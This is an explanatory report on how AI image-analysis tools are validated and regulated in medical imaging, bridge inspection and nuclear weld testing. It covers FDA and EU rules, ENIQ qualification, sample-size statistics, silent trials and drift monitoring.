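Vision-language models that answer in free text are harder to fit into this system. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper with 26 questions about how to regulate devices that use generative AI. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says that the paper is not guidance and does not change policy, and leaves open whether the ideas would need new laws.

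The FDA suggests judging each software function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Independence has four levels: giving information, directing someone towards an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, gives some examples from the FDA's paper. Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat without a doctor would carry less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Advice to a patient about chest pain would rank high even though the software only provides information. Adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction would not make it less directive.

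The FDA is also considering whether software for patients is riskier than software for doctors, because patients are less able to spot a wrong answer. In medical imaging, a draft report sent directly to a patient would then be considered riskier than the same draft checked by a radiologist. Covington points out that the paper does not explain how the two scales would correspond to the existing device classes, or which functions count as medical devices.

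**Evaluation before sale.** No company can test every question a user might ask, so the FDA is considering an approach modelled on how doctors qualify. A device would first take a set of standard tests covering up to ten areas. These include recognising emergencies, staying within its approved scope, admitting uncertainty, and giving consistent answers when someone repeats or rewords a question. The company would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, using one or more of five methods:

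1. Running the device on past patients' data.
2. Running it in a working clinic while hiding its output from the people providing care.
3. Having actors play patients.
4. Asking clinicians to judge its output on real cases.
5. Conducting a prospective study, which may be a randomised trial.

The company would have to test the finished device, not just the foundation model inside it. This is sensible because prompts, filters and added data can change a model's answers. But the ten areas, as Innolitics summarises them, do not include a test with the image removed. A model could therefore still do well without reading scans properly, as in *Mirage* and *The Illusion of Readiness*. The later checks on real cases would be more likely to detect this, but only if they included enough cases in which the patient's history does not reveal the diagnosis.

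In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) raises a more basic objection. Companies normally set pass marks from a design specification, but the paper does not discuss how to write a specification for a device that gives varying answers and may keep changing.

**Monitoring after sale.** The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Companies might repeat the standard tests regularly, have clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watch for falling performance. Innolitics strongly supports this approach because a study before sale covers only one version of the software and one group of patients. It also has a commercial interest, since lighter requirements before sale would save its clients money. Lenz notes that the FDA has accepted a similar approach in earlier guidance but has been reluctant to apply it.

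How well reviewing random samples would protect patients depends on how common the disease is. Suppose a cancer detector has a true sensitivity of 80% instead of the 90% its maker measured, and clinicians review 1,000 random mammograms. At the prevalence in the Swiss screening data, the sample would contain about six cancers, and the reviewers would expect about one miss at either sensitivity, so they could not tell the difference. Collecting 200 cancers would take more than 33,000 mammograms, and learning which women had cancer could take years. Sampling works much better for errors that are common and visible in the output, such as a report that mentions an earlier scan when none exists.

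A device can also change when another company updates the foundation model inside it. The FDA asks how device makers should detect such changes and which ones need its permission, and mentions change control plans as one option. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), describes another idea, in which a foundation model's developer could choose to send the FDA a confidential file that device makers could then refer to in their applications. Developers may have little reason to send one, and the FDA asks what would make the file useful.

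The FDA received more than 500 comments on its framework for generative AI medical devices, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. One of them, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), supports the two risk scales but asks for refinements. Drafting guidance on generative AI is among the FDA's top priorities for fiscal 2027, but formal policy could still be years away, since the 2019 paper on AI devices led to key guidance only several years later.

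### Risk classes and notified bodies in Europe

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation has four risk classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment is normally at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious harm to health or lead to surgery, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. The same image-reading method can therefore fall into different classes depending on the disease and how doctors use the result.

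For most devices above class I, the manufacturer applies to a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to check devices. The notified body examines the manufacturer's quality system and technical documents, including the clinical evaluation, which sets out the evidence that the device is safe and performs as intended. If satisfied, it issues a certificate, and the manufacturer can put the CE mark on the device and sell it throughout the EU. Manufacturers can certify many class I devices themselves.

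A European manufacturer does not need a predicate, although it can use clinical data from an equivalent device under certain conditions. It must keep collecting evidence after the product goes on sale. Competing products with a CE mark can still perform differently, as the London comparison of eye-screening systems showed.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, treats an AI medical device as high-risk if a notified body has to assess it. This covers the vast majority of AI devices, including diagnostic imaging software, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. Many of the duties correspond to failures that researchers have found in medical imaging:

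| Duty | What the manufacturer must do | A failure it could help prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Use relevant training and test data that represent the intended patients and settings well enough | A pneumonia model that recognises the hospital |
| Accuracy | Achieve a suitable level of accuracy and state it in the instructions | A clinic relying on a score that doesn't apply to its patients |
| Robustness | Make the system withstand errors and changes in the conditions of use | A cancer detector that misses more on another make of machine |
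| Logging | Make the system record events automatically | An error that nobody can trace afterwards |
| Human oversight | Let users understand the system's limits, overrule it and stop it | A radiologist following a wrong suggestion |

The Act specifically mentions automation bias, which the Medical Device Regulation does not. Other duties cover risk management, documents, cybersecurity and monitoring after sale.

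The Act sets neither a minimum sensitivity nor the number of hospitals a test must include. Technical standards are supposed to supply much of the detail, but they were not ready by the original deadlines. Even a good standard for human oversight might not prevent automation bias, since the radiologists in the mammography experiments were free to overrule the software.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed the duties. For AI in medical devices, the start date moved from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. For stand-alone high-risk systems, a separate category that includes some uses in critical infrastructure, it moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027.

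According to the law firm Cooley, a manufacturer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a device model before the AI Act's deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, provided its design does not change significantly. This could discourage useful updates, since retraining an older device's software might bring it under the full rules. The Act reduces this problem for systems that keep learning after sale, because changes that the manufacturer planned and documented for the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. American change control plans work in much the same way.

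### The dispute over two sets of rules

MedTech Europe (2026), which represents device makers, wants the AI requirements placed inside the medical device rules, arguing that this would avoid overlapping obligations while keeping safety standards high. The AI and device rules both already require risk management, technical documents and monitoring after sale. If companies have to prove the same things twice, they may spend money on paperwork instead of better tests, and patients may wait longer for useful software.

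The case for keeping both laws is that they are not equivalent. The Medical Device Regulation covers devices as different as bandages and heart valves, and it barely addresses training data, automatic logs or people's tendency to trust software. Those are some of the most important weaknesses of image-reading models. If lawmakers removed medical devices from the AI Act's direct scope before writing matching requirements elsewhere, they could leave a gap. Companies can already avoid some duplication by combining both sets of documents in one quality system, as Taylor Wessing recommends.

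During negotiations on the 2026 regulation, the European Parliament proposed removing medical devices from the AI Act's direct scope, but the final text kept them in. Machinery was removed, and the Commission must now write AI requirements into the machinery rules. For medical devices, the Commission gained a narrower power to limit AI Act requirements where the device rules already contain equivalent ones, as the law firm White & Case explains in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The regulation also lets an organisation apply once to become a notified body under both the AI Act and the device rules, and some existing notified bodies can assess high-risk AI while they wait for a decision.

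In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a revision of the medical device rules that would make them the main framework for AI devices and limit how far the AI Act applies. Negotiations were under way in June 2026. If the revision keeps specific duties on data, logging and human oversight, a single assessment could protect patients as well as two separate ones. Manufacturers cannot assume the revision will be adopted, so they need to prepare for both laws by August 2028.

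## How bridge and nuclear inspection approve new methods

A company usually needs clearance or a certificate before it can sell software for reading mammograms, but in the United States, Japan and the European Union it does not appear to need either to sell software for finding cracks in bridges. Governments regulate bridge inspections and the people who carry them out, but leave owners and inspectors to decide whether a tool is good enough. Lloyd's Register's *Guidance Note for the Use of Machine Learning and AI in NDE*, which covers industries such as shipping, also leaves responsibility for the outcome with qualified people.

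Two arrangements come closer to approval. Japan tests inspection products and publishes the results, and nuclear power companies put important inspection methods through a formal demonstration called qualification.

### The American bridge standards

Federal highway bridge rules regulate inspectors in much more detail than their tools. Under the rules in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, a qualified team leader must be at the bridge and take an active part throughout every routine, in-depth and underwater inspection. An agency therefore can't replace a routine inspection by sending only a drone pilot to the bridge and having an engineer study the pictures at a desk.

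A professional engineer can become a team leader with six months of bridge inspection experience, and someone without a degree can with five years. Candidates must also pass an approved training course. None of these requirements is a practical test of crack finding like the one at Purdue, where experience did not predict performance.

Routine bridge inspections normally take place at least every 24 months. The Federal Register (2022) notice of the current rules allows up to 48 months for bridges that meet specific criteria. An owner who does a more detailed risk assessment can go beyond 48 months but must add a simpler inspection for major problems in between. Agencies can also take extra photographs between inspections, and software could be especially useful there. In Memphis, drone video showed a crack two years before anyone noticed the fracture.

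The rules are strictest for steel members whose failure could bring down part or all of a bridge because nothing else would carry their load. The tie girder at Memphis was one of these. The Code of Federal Regulations' *National Bridge Inspection Standards* require a hands-on inspection of such members, from within arm's length. Inspectors can add other techniques, but a drone photograph taken from several metres away does not meet that requirement, however well a program analyses it. For other parts of a bridge, a team leader can use drones and image analysis as aids, and the standards set no minimum accuracy for these aids.

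### Japan's catalogue of tested products

Japan inspects every road bridge at least 2 metres long every five years. Guidance from the transport ministry (国土交通省), *道路橋定期点検要領（技術的助言）* (2024), calls for close visual inspection or another method that supports an equivalent assessment. The ministry publishes a catalogue of products to help inspectors choose other methods. The catalogue listed 407 products in April 2026, including 91 that take or process images of bridges, according to the ministry's *点検支援技術性能カタログを拡充* (2026).

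The Japan Bridge Engineering Center runs the application process for bridge products. Its rules, *「橋梁の点検支援技術」に関する公募要領* (橋梁調査会, 2025), exclude methods that depend on an engineer's subjective judgement or that no standard test can measure. A developer must already have tried the product on a real structure or a realistic model. Tests normally take place at a government-managed site. The developer pays for the measurements and analysis, and the ministry pays for evaluating them.

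In December 2025, developers tested several products at the Fukushima Robot Test Field. They photographed mortar panels containing cracks of five widths, which observers had measured with a crack gauge. The ministry's test sheets give these errors for a camera on a robotic arm and for a phone app, both now in the catalogue:

| True crack width | Error of robotic camera | Error of phone app |
|---|---|---|
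| 0.05 mm | 0.06 mm | 0.74 mm |
| 0.1 mm | 0.04 mm | 0.76 mm |
| 0.2 mm | 0.03 mm | 0.73 mm |
| 0.3 mm | 0.09 mm | 0.50 mm |
| 1.0 mm | 0.23 mm | 0.13 mm |

The app was about five times faster, covering nearly 12 square metres in 95 seconds, but its errors on fine cracks were larger than the cracks' widths. On a pier with eight mock cracks, it reported widths of 0.93 to 3.45 mm for six and did not report the other two. The robotic camera reported all eight, with widths of 0.16 to 0.73 mm.

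A product in the catalogue has published test results, but an inspector still has to read them. The organisers can leave out a product that has no prospect of practical use, but their rules set no minimum accuracy for cracks. An engineer who needs to tell a 0.2 mm crack from a 0.5 mm one could see from the sheets that the app is unsuitable. The same app did much better on four patches of broken concrete. Its sheet gives a relative error of 37.5% for their area, but readers can catch this mistake because the four measurements printed there work out at about 16%.

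The crack sheets don't report how often each product marks a crack where there is none, although one of the panels has no crack. They also report errors for only a few artificial cracks on clean panels, which are probably easier than cracks on old, stained concrete. A sheet for a system that inspects suspension cables for paint damage gives something closer to a detection rate. In the company's own test, six cameras found every artificial mark 2 mm across or larger, but only 24 of 60 marks 1.5 mm across.

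On national highways, inspectors have used support technologies by default for certain tasks since fiscal 2022. The bridge tasks listed in 国土交通省's *直轄国道における点検支援技術の活用原則化* are photographing places that are hard to see up close, making 3D photographic records, drawing damage maps and measuring the riverbed around foundations. Inspectors can make an exception if the technology would not save work or maintain quality. They generally choose products from the catalogue, but 国土交通省's *橋梁・トンネル 点検支援技術 性能カタログ* (2024) also allows unlisted products if the contractor supplies the same performance figures and the products suit the job.

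The inspector remains responsible for classifying the bridge's condition, and may skip the close visual inspection of some members only if the classification will clearly be just as reliable without it. The crack sheets alone can't establish this, because they measure how well a product records damage, not whether an inspector using it reaches the right conclusion.

A product needs a new test if its developer changes a component that the published figures depend on. This requirement should cover a retrained network, although the application rules do not mention retraining. They also do not require the training images to include particular structures or types of damage. If a structure has damage unlike anything in the training images, the inspector has only the stated conditions of use and the test results for guidance.

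### Qualifying a nuclear inspection

Nuclear power plants inspect pipes, welds and pressure vessels with non-destructive testing, which looks for flaws without damaging the part. The usual method is ultrasound. A probe sends sound into the metal, and cracks reflect some of it back. The European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ), a group led by power companies, publishes the qualification method that European countries use as a basis for their own rules. The American nuclear code has a similar system called performance demonstration.

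Qualification begins with a defect specification. According to ENIQ's *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026), the plant operator describes the component and the types, sizes, positions and orientations of the flaws that inspectors must find. These may be flaws that have already appeared in similar components or that engineers have reason to expect. The operator also sets the required detection rate, any limit on false calls and the acceptable error in measuring a flaw. ENIQ considers qualification impossible if nobody can specify the flaws.

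That rule would exclude many claims about bridge software, such as "finds structural damage," which is too vague to qualify. A developer could instead try to qualify a program for finding fatigue cracks over 2 inches long beside a certain type of weld, seen from a stated distance.

The next step is the technical justification, a written argument that the method can find the specified flaws. It is needed because testing alone would take too many specimens. Each kind of flaw, like each disease a system diagnoses, needs about 30 examples with no misses to show a detection rate of at least 90%. Ten combinations of flaw type and position would therefore need about 300 flaws, and realistic test pieces are expensive.

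The justification fills the gaps with physical reasoning, computer models, laboratory results and experience from working plants. For example, engineers can calculate which crack angles reflect the least sound, test those and argue that cracks at other angles are easier to detect. They must also identify the essential parameters, meaning the conditions that significantly affect the result, and state the range over which the qualification is valid. For a camera inspecting a bridge, the essential parameters would probably include the lighting and the camera's distance from the surface.

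Practical trials then test the method on specimens with deliberate flaws, usually including the hardest ones to find. In an open trial, inspectors know about the flaws and must explain their results in detail to the qualification body, the panel that assesses the method. In a blind trial, they do not know where the flaws are. Supervisors watch blind trials continuously, hide the specimens' identification marks and lock away the drawings. ENIQ also warns supervisors not to let anyone remove data, especially if the equipment has electronic memory. Inspectors may practise on other specimens, but blind trials should not reuse them.

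ENIQ recommends qualifying the procedure and equipment separately from the people. The qualification body judges the procedure by its technical justification and, if necessary, open trials, and can use blind trials to test the people. If an inspector fails with a procedure that has already passed, the inspector is probably at fault. A procedure's certificate can last indefinitely if nothing relevant changes, but a person's certificate should expire. American bridge inspection has no comparable way to tell whether a poor result comes from the method or the inspector.

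The qualification panel can belong to the power company, provided it is independent of commercial and operational pressure. The nuclear regulator uses the panel's certificate as evidence but makes its own decision about approval. ENIQ doesn't expect every routine inspection to go through qualification. It also says that qualification alone cannot ensure good human performance in the plant, where time pressure and poor management can affect the work. The failures at Memphis were also failures of human performance on the job.

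### Fitting machine learning into qualification

One of ENIQ's ordinary rules is that a procedure must set out every step in the decision, because otherwise the result may depend too much on one expert's experience. Neural networks conflict with this rule because no one can write out their decisions step by step.

ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021) treats a trained model as ordinary software with a fixed version number. Developers must freeze the model before qualification, so it can't keep learning from new inspections. A second copy can learn in the background, but inspectors may not use its results until it has been qualified as a new version. The standards organisation ASTM (2021) also limits its guide on software-assisted defect recognition to systems that stay fixed after qualification.

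ENIQ expects the justification to rely more on experiments for a network than for an ultrasonic beam, because physical reasoning explains less about the network. This makes qualification harder. If a probe detects a small crack, physics may give good reason to expect it to detect a larger one of the same kind, but a network may miss the larger crack because it looks unlike the training examples.

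Developers must describe their training data in enough detail for the panel to judge whether it covers the specified flaws and includes enough material without flaws. They must also disclose any simulated flaws or altered copies of real data. ENIQ separates three sets of data: one for training, one for checking the model during development, and one that the qualification body controls and uses only for the final assessment. The third set makes a model less likely to pass by luck after repeated attempts, provided the panel does not reveal too much after each one.

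For machine learning, ENIQ recommends replacing the separate open and blind trials with a single blind trial. The panel may require the model to find every flaw above the specified size. With only ten such flaws in the trial, a model that finds 90% of them on average would have a 35% chance of passing (0.9¹⁰). The panel can add smaller flaws to see how much margin the model has. It can also treat flaw types that were rare in the training data as worst cases, even if a human inspector would find them easily. This directly tests the model on flaws unlike those in its training data, but only if the panel thinks to include them.

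How much of the model needs qualifying depends on its role. If it clears areas that no person will check, the panel must concentrate on missed flaws. ENIQ concludes that even a model used only to check a human's finished analysis needs qualification, because people may come to depend on it. Under this rule, a company couldn't avoid testing its software by saying an inspector makes the final decision.

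Qualification bodies consulted for *Machine learning for NDT in the Finnish nuclear industry* thought the existing framework was flexible enough to include machine-learning systems.

### American tests of learned flaw detection

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is funding machine learning research partly because the industry expects a shortage of qualified analysts. According to NRC slides, the work should help staff judge requests from power companies and proposed changes to the inspection code.

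In *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis*, Elen, Prowant and colleagues (2025) tested a commercial system made by the Finnish company Trueflaw. One of the eight contributors to ENIQ's machine-learning guidance works there. The researchers scanned welds between different metals, using the same procedure Trueflaw had used to collect its training data. The system found 92.5% of the flaws and missed three, which implies that it found 37 of 40. Its precision was 44%, so it also made about 47 false calls.

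Elen also reports, in *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections*, that an updated model found every flaw but made more false calls. That may be a worthwhile trade-off if an analyst can dismiss false calls quickly. But a lower operating threshold could have the same effect, so the result does not show that the new model was better at telling flaws from harmless echoes.

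The team's experiments with its own networks show more clearly that a network can miss unfamiliar flaws. They trained a network on ultrasound images of a steel plate with four saw cuts, each about 100 mm long and 30% of the way through the metal. They then tested it on images of a pipe section with three cracks grown by repeated heating and cooling. The network classified all 480 images as sound, so it missed the cracks in all 128 images that contained them. It was still right about 73% of the images because the other 352 did show sound metal.

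ENIQ suggests watching for a rise in false calls as an early warning that a model is receiving unfamiliar data, since an inspection offers far more chances for a false call than for a miss. In this test, the network missed every crack but made no false calls, so an operator relying on that warning would not have noticed the problem.

Transfer to other specimens was also hard to predict. A network trained on the same plate detected the flaws in 97% of the relevant images from a different pipe section, with no false calls. That pipe contained saw cuts as well as cracks, which may have made its flaws easier to detect. The researchers did not separate the effects of flaw type and specimen shape, so the complete failure on the first pipe may not have been due to the cracks alone.

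Elen and colleagues added shifted, noisier and otherwise altered copies of their images to the training data. This raised the area under the ROC curve for one type of network from about 0.6–0.98 to at least 0.97. They left for future work the question of whether a model needs retraining for each plant. If it does, each plant's version might need its own qualification evidence, which would reduce the savings from automation.

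### Does the EU AI Act cover structural inspection?

The EU's AI Act could bring some inspection models under stricter rules by classing them as high-risk, which can happen in two ways. The first covers products, and safety components of products, that need an outside assessment under certain EU laws. This is how diagnostic software becomes high-risk. Those laws include the ones on medical devices and lifts but not the one on construction products, and a program that analyses photographs after a flight is not a safety component of the drone. This route will therefore rarely apply to inspection models.

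The second route is a list of sensitive uses. In the text adopted in 2024, the list includes safety components "in the management and operation of" road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. This part of the list does not cover ordinary buildings, so a model that inspects an apartment block's façade would probably not be high-risk.

Road bridges are a less clear case. Inspection results can determine whether traffic may cross, which is an argument for including the model. But the Act refers to road traffic, not roads, and examining concrete every two years is closer to maintenance than to managing traffic. The Act's definition of a safety component includes one whose failure endangers people, as a missed crack could. However, its introductory text describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect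 the infrastructure or people, and a crack report that an engineer reads weeks later protects a bridge only indirectly.

The same introductory text gives systems that monitor water pressure as an example, so a system need not act on its own to count as a safety component. A camera that continuously watches a damaged girder and triggers a road closure would therefore be much more likely to qualify than a program that sorts inspection photographs. A model that checks welds in a working power station is also a stronger candidate than most bridge software, because electricity supply is on the list.

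A listed use can be exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for example because the system only does preparatory work for a human assessment. Software that sorts photographs by bridge part might qualify. Software that decides which photographs nobody needs to look at would be harder to exempt, since a miss could directly change the inspection result. The Act requires the European Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples, which developers should check before relying on either reading.

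Even if bridge software were classified as high-risk, it would not receive the equivalent of medical approval. The developer would have to meet the Act's duties on data, accuracy and human oversight, which now start in December 2027 for this group. But for the listed infrastructure uses, developers assess their own compliance, without a notified body. A bridge owner would still need to arrange independent tests to learn how many cracks the model misses.

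## What a sufficient validation would have to show

Bridge owners and hospitals can use much the same method to find out how many cracks or tumours a program misses. The table sets out six steps, in order, for two example programs. One flags cracks at least 0.3 mm wide in drone photographs of concrete bridges, and the other helps radiologists read mammograms.

| Step | Crack program | Mammogram program |
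|---|---|---|
| Intended use | State the crack width, camera, distance, type of concrete and what inspectors do with a flag | State the women, the machines and whether a radiologist still reads every image |
| External test | Run a fixed version on bridges that played no part in its development | Run a fixed version on patients from hospitals that played no part |
| Silent trial | Run it on this year's photographs without showing inspectors the output | Run it on each day's mammograms without showing radiologists the output |
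| Test of people with the system | Compare inspectors with and without the flags | Compare radiologists with and without the program, as in MASAI |
| Limited release | Use it on a few bridges while normal inspections continue | Use it in a few clinics while double reading continues |
| Monitoring | Keep looking for missed cracks | Keep looking for missed cancers |

A result applies to one version of a program used in one way, so the first step determines what the others have to test. Published studies often omit even the version. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* looked at 36 commercial programs that analyse eye images and 131 studies of them. Only 27% of the studies reported the version, and seven of the programs had no published peer-reviewed evidence.

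### How many flaws a test needs

Only 22% of those eye studies included a sample-size calculation, although the simplest one takes a single line. If a program finds each flaw with probability *p*, its chance of finding all *n* flaws in a test is *pⁿ*. To have 95% confidence in a perfect score, a tester chooses *n* so that a program with exactly the minimum acceptable *p* would have at most a 5% chance of getting one:

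*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln *p*

For a detection rate of 90%, this gives 28.4, so the test needs 29 flaws and the program must find them all. For 99%, it gives 298.07, or 299 flaws. PEX Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3* points out that 100 tests without a failure give only 63% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

A larger test can allow some misses. AFGROW's *POD Analysis*, part of an online engineering handbook, lists finding 45 of 46 flaws, 59 of 61 or 98 of 103 as equivalent to finding 29 of 29. The larger tests are less likely to fail a good program. A program that finds 97.6% of flaws would fail the 29-flaw test about half the time.

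The tester has to choose the number of flaws in advance. Suppose a program misses one of 29 flaws and the developer adds another 17 in the hope of reaching 45 of 46. This second chance raises the overall probability that a program with a true detection rate of exactly 90% will pass from under 5% to about 7%. The flaws should also be close to the smallest size that matters, because a developer could otherwise inflate the count with cracks so wide that any program would find them.

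A test also needs items without flaws. *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration*, written for NASA by Koshti, Parker and colleagues (2021), notes that an inspector who called every item flawed would have a detection rate of 100%. Its examples limit false calls to 1%, again with 95% confidence. In a simple yes-or-no test, meeting that limit requires 299 flawless items with no false calls.

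No program for reading mammograms finds every cancer, so testers must estimate its sensitivity. If the true sensitivity is about 90%, estimating it to within 3 percentage points with 95% confidence requires 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.03², or about 384 cancers. At the prevalence in the Swiss screening data, finding that many would take about 67,000 consecutive examinations. Testers usually add extra cancer cases to the test set instead, which works for estimating sensitivity but not precision, because precision depends on prevalence.

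### Why 300 flaws can count as 81

These formulas treat every result as independent. Ten cracks in one bridge share the same concrete, weathering and camera, so a program that struggles with one of them may struggle with them all. Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation, *ρ*. It is 0 if results from the same bridge are no more alike than results from different bridges, and 1 if they are always identical. With *m* flaws from each bridge, a test of *n* flaws contains about as much information as this many independent ones:

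effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Suppose a test has 300 flaws, ten from each of 30 bridges, and *ρ* is 0.3. The divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 300 flaws count as about 81 independent ones. A perfect score would then support a detection rate of about 96%, not 99%. To reach the equivalent of 299 independent flaws, the tester would need about 1,110 flaws from 111 bridges, or one flaw from each of 299 bridges. Adding more flaws from the same 30 bridges would hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed 30 / 0.3 = 100.

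These figures are approximate because the formula describes the uncertainty of an average and only roughly fits a test without misses. The tester also can't estimate *ρ* from such a test and has to take it from earlier results.

The same reasoning applies to patients. Correlations within a hospital may be much lower, but each hospital contributes many more cases. With an invented *ρ* of 0.02, 300 patients with cancer would count as follows:

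| Source of the 300 patients | Effective number |
|---|---|
| 30 hospitals, 10 patients each | 254 |
| 3 hospitals, 100 patients each | 101 |
| 1 hospital | 43 |

The last row matters to a developer who wants to sell the program elsewhere. If the hospital only wants to know how well the program works on its own patients, all 300 count. A hospital can therefore learn more about its own risk from a small local test than from a larger test somewhere else. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, consider the lack of such local evidence a major gap.

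Repeated images of one patient are also a cluster. *The silent trial*, a study of a program for detecting blocked kidneys, treated each patient's successive ultrasound scans as independent, although they provide less evidence than the same number of scans from different patients would.

### Running the system without showing the results

In a silent trial, a hospital runs the program on new patients as they arrive but hides the output from the doctors treating them. *STEP* (Campanella, Croken and colleagues, 2026) describes software for running such trials on programs that analyse microscope slides. Three institutions used it with a program that predicts a genetic mutation in lung cancer. The software regularly searches for new cases, sends each slide to the program and records the result or failure. The searches overlap in time to avoid missing cases, and a unique key for each slide prevents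 duplicate runs.

These records can show what share of eligible patients the system found, how often it failed and how long each result took. A test on stored images usually can't measure any of this. Timing matters because a correct prediction is useless if it arrives after the doctor has chosen a treatment. Campanella and colleagues showed that the same trial software could run at three sites, but they said this does not establish that a model is safe or effective.

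A silent trial measures accuracy only if someone finds out the correct answers. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* screened 891 papers and found 75 such trials. Most reported technical measures such as the area under the ROC curve, but far fewer described checking the outputs against what was actually wrong with the patients at that site. There were no formal guidelines for running these trials. Some of the researchers want them to become mandatory, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

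A bridge agency could run a program on photographs it is already taking, without showing inspectors the results, then send inspectors to look closely at a random sample of flagged and unflagged places. Someone should still see the most serious flags immediately, because no agency could justify leaving a possible fracture unexamined to avoid biasing the comparison.

### Testing people with the system and releasing it to a few sites

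A silent trial can't show how people respond to the output. Randomised trials can, but *AI as an intervention* notes that they are expensive and recommends running silent trials first. A smaller experiment can have inspectors or radiologists assess the same cases with and without the program, including some that the program gets wrong. It needs enough people as well as enough cases, because one person's answers aren't independent of each other.

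Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues (2026) describe one of their models, DeepRV, in *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform*. It uses X-ray video of the heart's arteries to judge how well the right side of the heart is pumping. With its help, cardiologists' accuracy rose from 72.1% to 77.6% and medical students' from 43.5% to 64.0%. The students with AI were still less accurate than the cardiologists without it, so a hospital could not use it to replace expertise. The model's area under the ROC curve was 0.83 in 82 patients with a severe type of heart attack. But the researchers also report 0.65 for such patients overall and 0.55, barely better than guessing, for those with a blockage in the right coronary artery.

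PACS-AI is free software that fetches new scans from a hospital's image archive, runs models on them and shows the results in a viewer that doctors already know. Kadoury and colleagues, who include its developers, have installed it at six hospitals. Four of them use it mainly on old scans, and the usage figures come only from the Montreal Heart Institute.

Over about six weeks in mid-2026, the Montreal system attempted 607 analyses and completed 515. All 92 failures occurred because the scan did not contain the kind of images the model needed. A conventional accuracy test would have left these cases out.

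Doctors also rated the models' reports, and 78.1% of the 638 ratings were positive. The most common complaint, in 41 of the 140 negative ratings, was a missed finding that mattered clinically. But doctors rated only 14.9% of the reports, which implies a total of about 4,280, and they looked more often at those that were flagged or seemed wrong. The share of unsatisfactory reports could be anywhere from about 3%, if every unrated report was good, to 88%, if every unrated report was bad. Both extremes are implausible, but the ratings alone can't narrow the range. A random sample of 200 reports would give an estimate to within about 6 percentage points.

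Some of the platform's safeguards would suit any limited release. The team found that different versions of a common software library could process images differently and change a model's results. Each model therefore comes with ten test examinations, which a hospital can use to check the model's output before using it. Models must pass a silent trial before doctors see their results. If performance later falls too far in some group of patients, the model returns to silent testing, and the hospital goes back to an earlier version if the problem persists.

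### Monitoring when the truth comes late or never

**Input drift** is a change over time in the images a program receives. Software can detect it without knowing any diagnoses, but it doesn't necessarily make the program less accurate. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, tested this with two chest X-ray networks. They altered the test images in 30 ways, such as blurring or rotating them, which gave 60 combinations of network and change. A monitor that compared the features each network extracted from the images raised an alarm in 97% of the combinations, and one that compared the networks' outputs did so in 52%. Yet in 22 of the 60, the network's calibration improved.

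The researchers then constructed a change that could do no harm. The last layer of each network multiplies a list of features *h* by a table of weights *W* and adds constants *b*. If a change *δ* satisfies *Wδ* = 0, then

*W*(*h* + *δ*) + *b* = *Wh* + *b*

and every output stays the same. The feature monitor raised an alarm in all six tests of such changes, and the output monitor in none. The opposite also happened. In two other networks, the team shifted the outputs directly, which made the predicted probabilities less accurate, and the feature monitor never raised an alarm.

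The two original networks were mediocre, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.73 and 0.71, but the harmless changes affected monitors of the two better networks in the same way. No monitor was best for every purpose. The average change in predicted probabilities was the best guide to a loss of accuracy in those probabilities, but a poor guide to how far the area under the curve would fall.

Real data show the same pattern. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays from an Ontario hospital group. Their monitor detected the arrival of COVID-19, but the model's ROC area hardly changed. Fernández-Narro and colleagues describe a model that identified life-threatening emergencies from dispatchers' notes. It did best on calls from 2020, probably because lockdown reduced the variety of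 emergencies.

Drift monitors also need many images. When Kore and colleagues increased the share of men in their samples, the monitor never detected the change with 500 images and detected it with 4,000 only after a 40% increase. A small hospital might take months to collect that many. Checking images one at a time is faster but less reliable. In Almansour and Tonguz's test on aerial photographs, single-image methods separated familiar from unfamiliar pictures with ROC areas of only 0.71 to 0.77. An alarm is therefore best used as a reason to collect new labels.

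**Sampled re-reading** provides some of those labels. Suppose a crack-detection program leaves 10,000 photographs of a bridge unflagged, 1,000 of which scored just below the threshold. Inspectors re-read 300 of those 1,000 and find cracks in 15, which suggests the program missed about 50 cracked photographs in that group. They also re-read 300 of the 9,000 lower-scoring photographs and find no cracks. The true rate there could still be as high as 1%, or 90 photographs, so checking only the borderline scores could overlook most of the misses. If the cracks are invisible in the photographs, inspectors also have to visit the bridge.

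**Delayed outcomes** include interval cancers and cracks that inspectors find at the next hands-on inspection. To learn from them, a hospital or agency has to store each image with its score and the program's version, then link it to the later finding. These records will overstate sensitivity if only flagged patients and places get a closer look.

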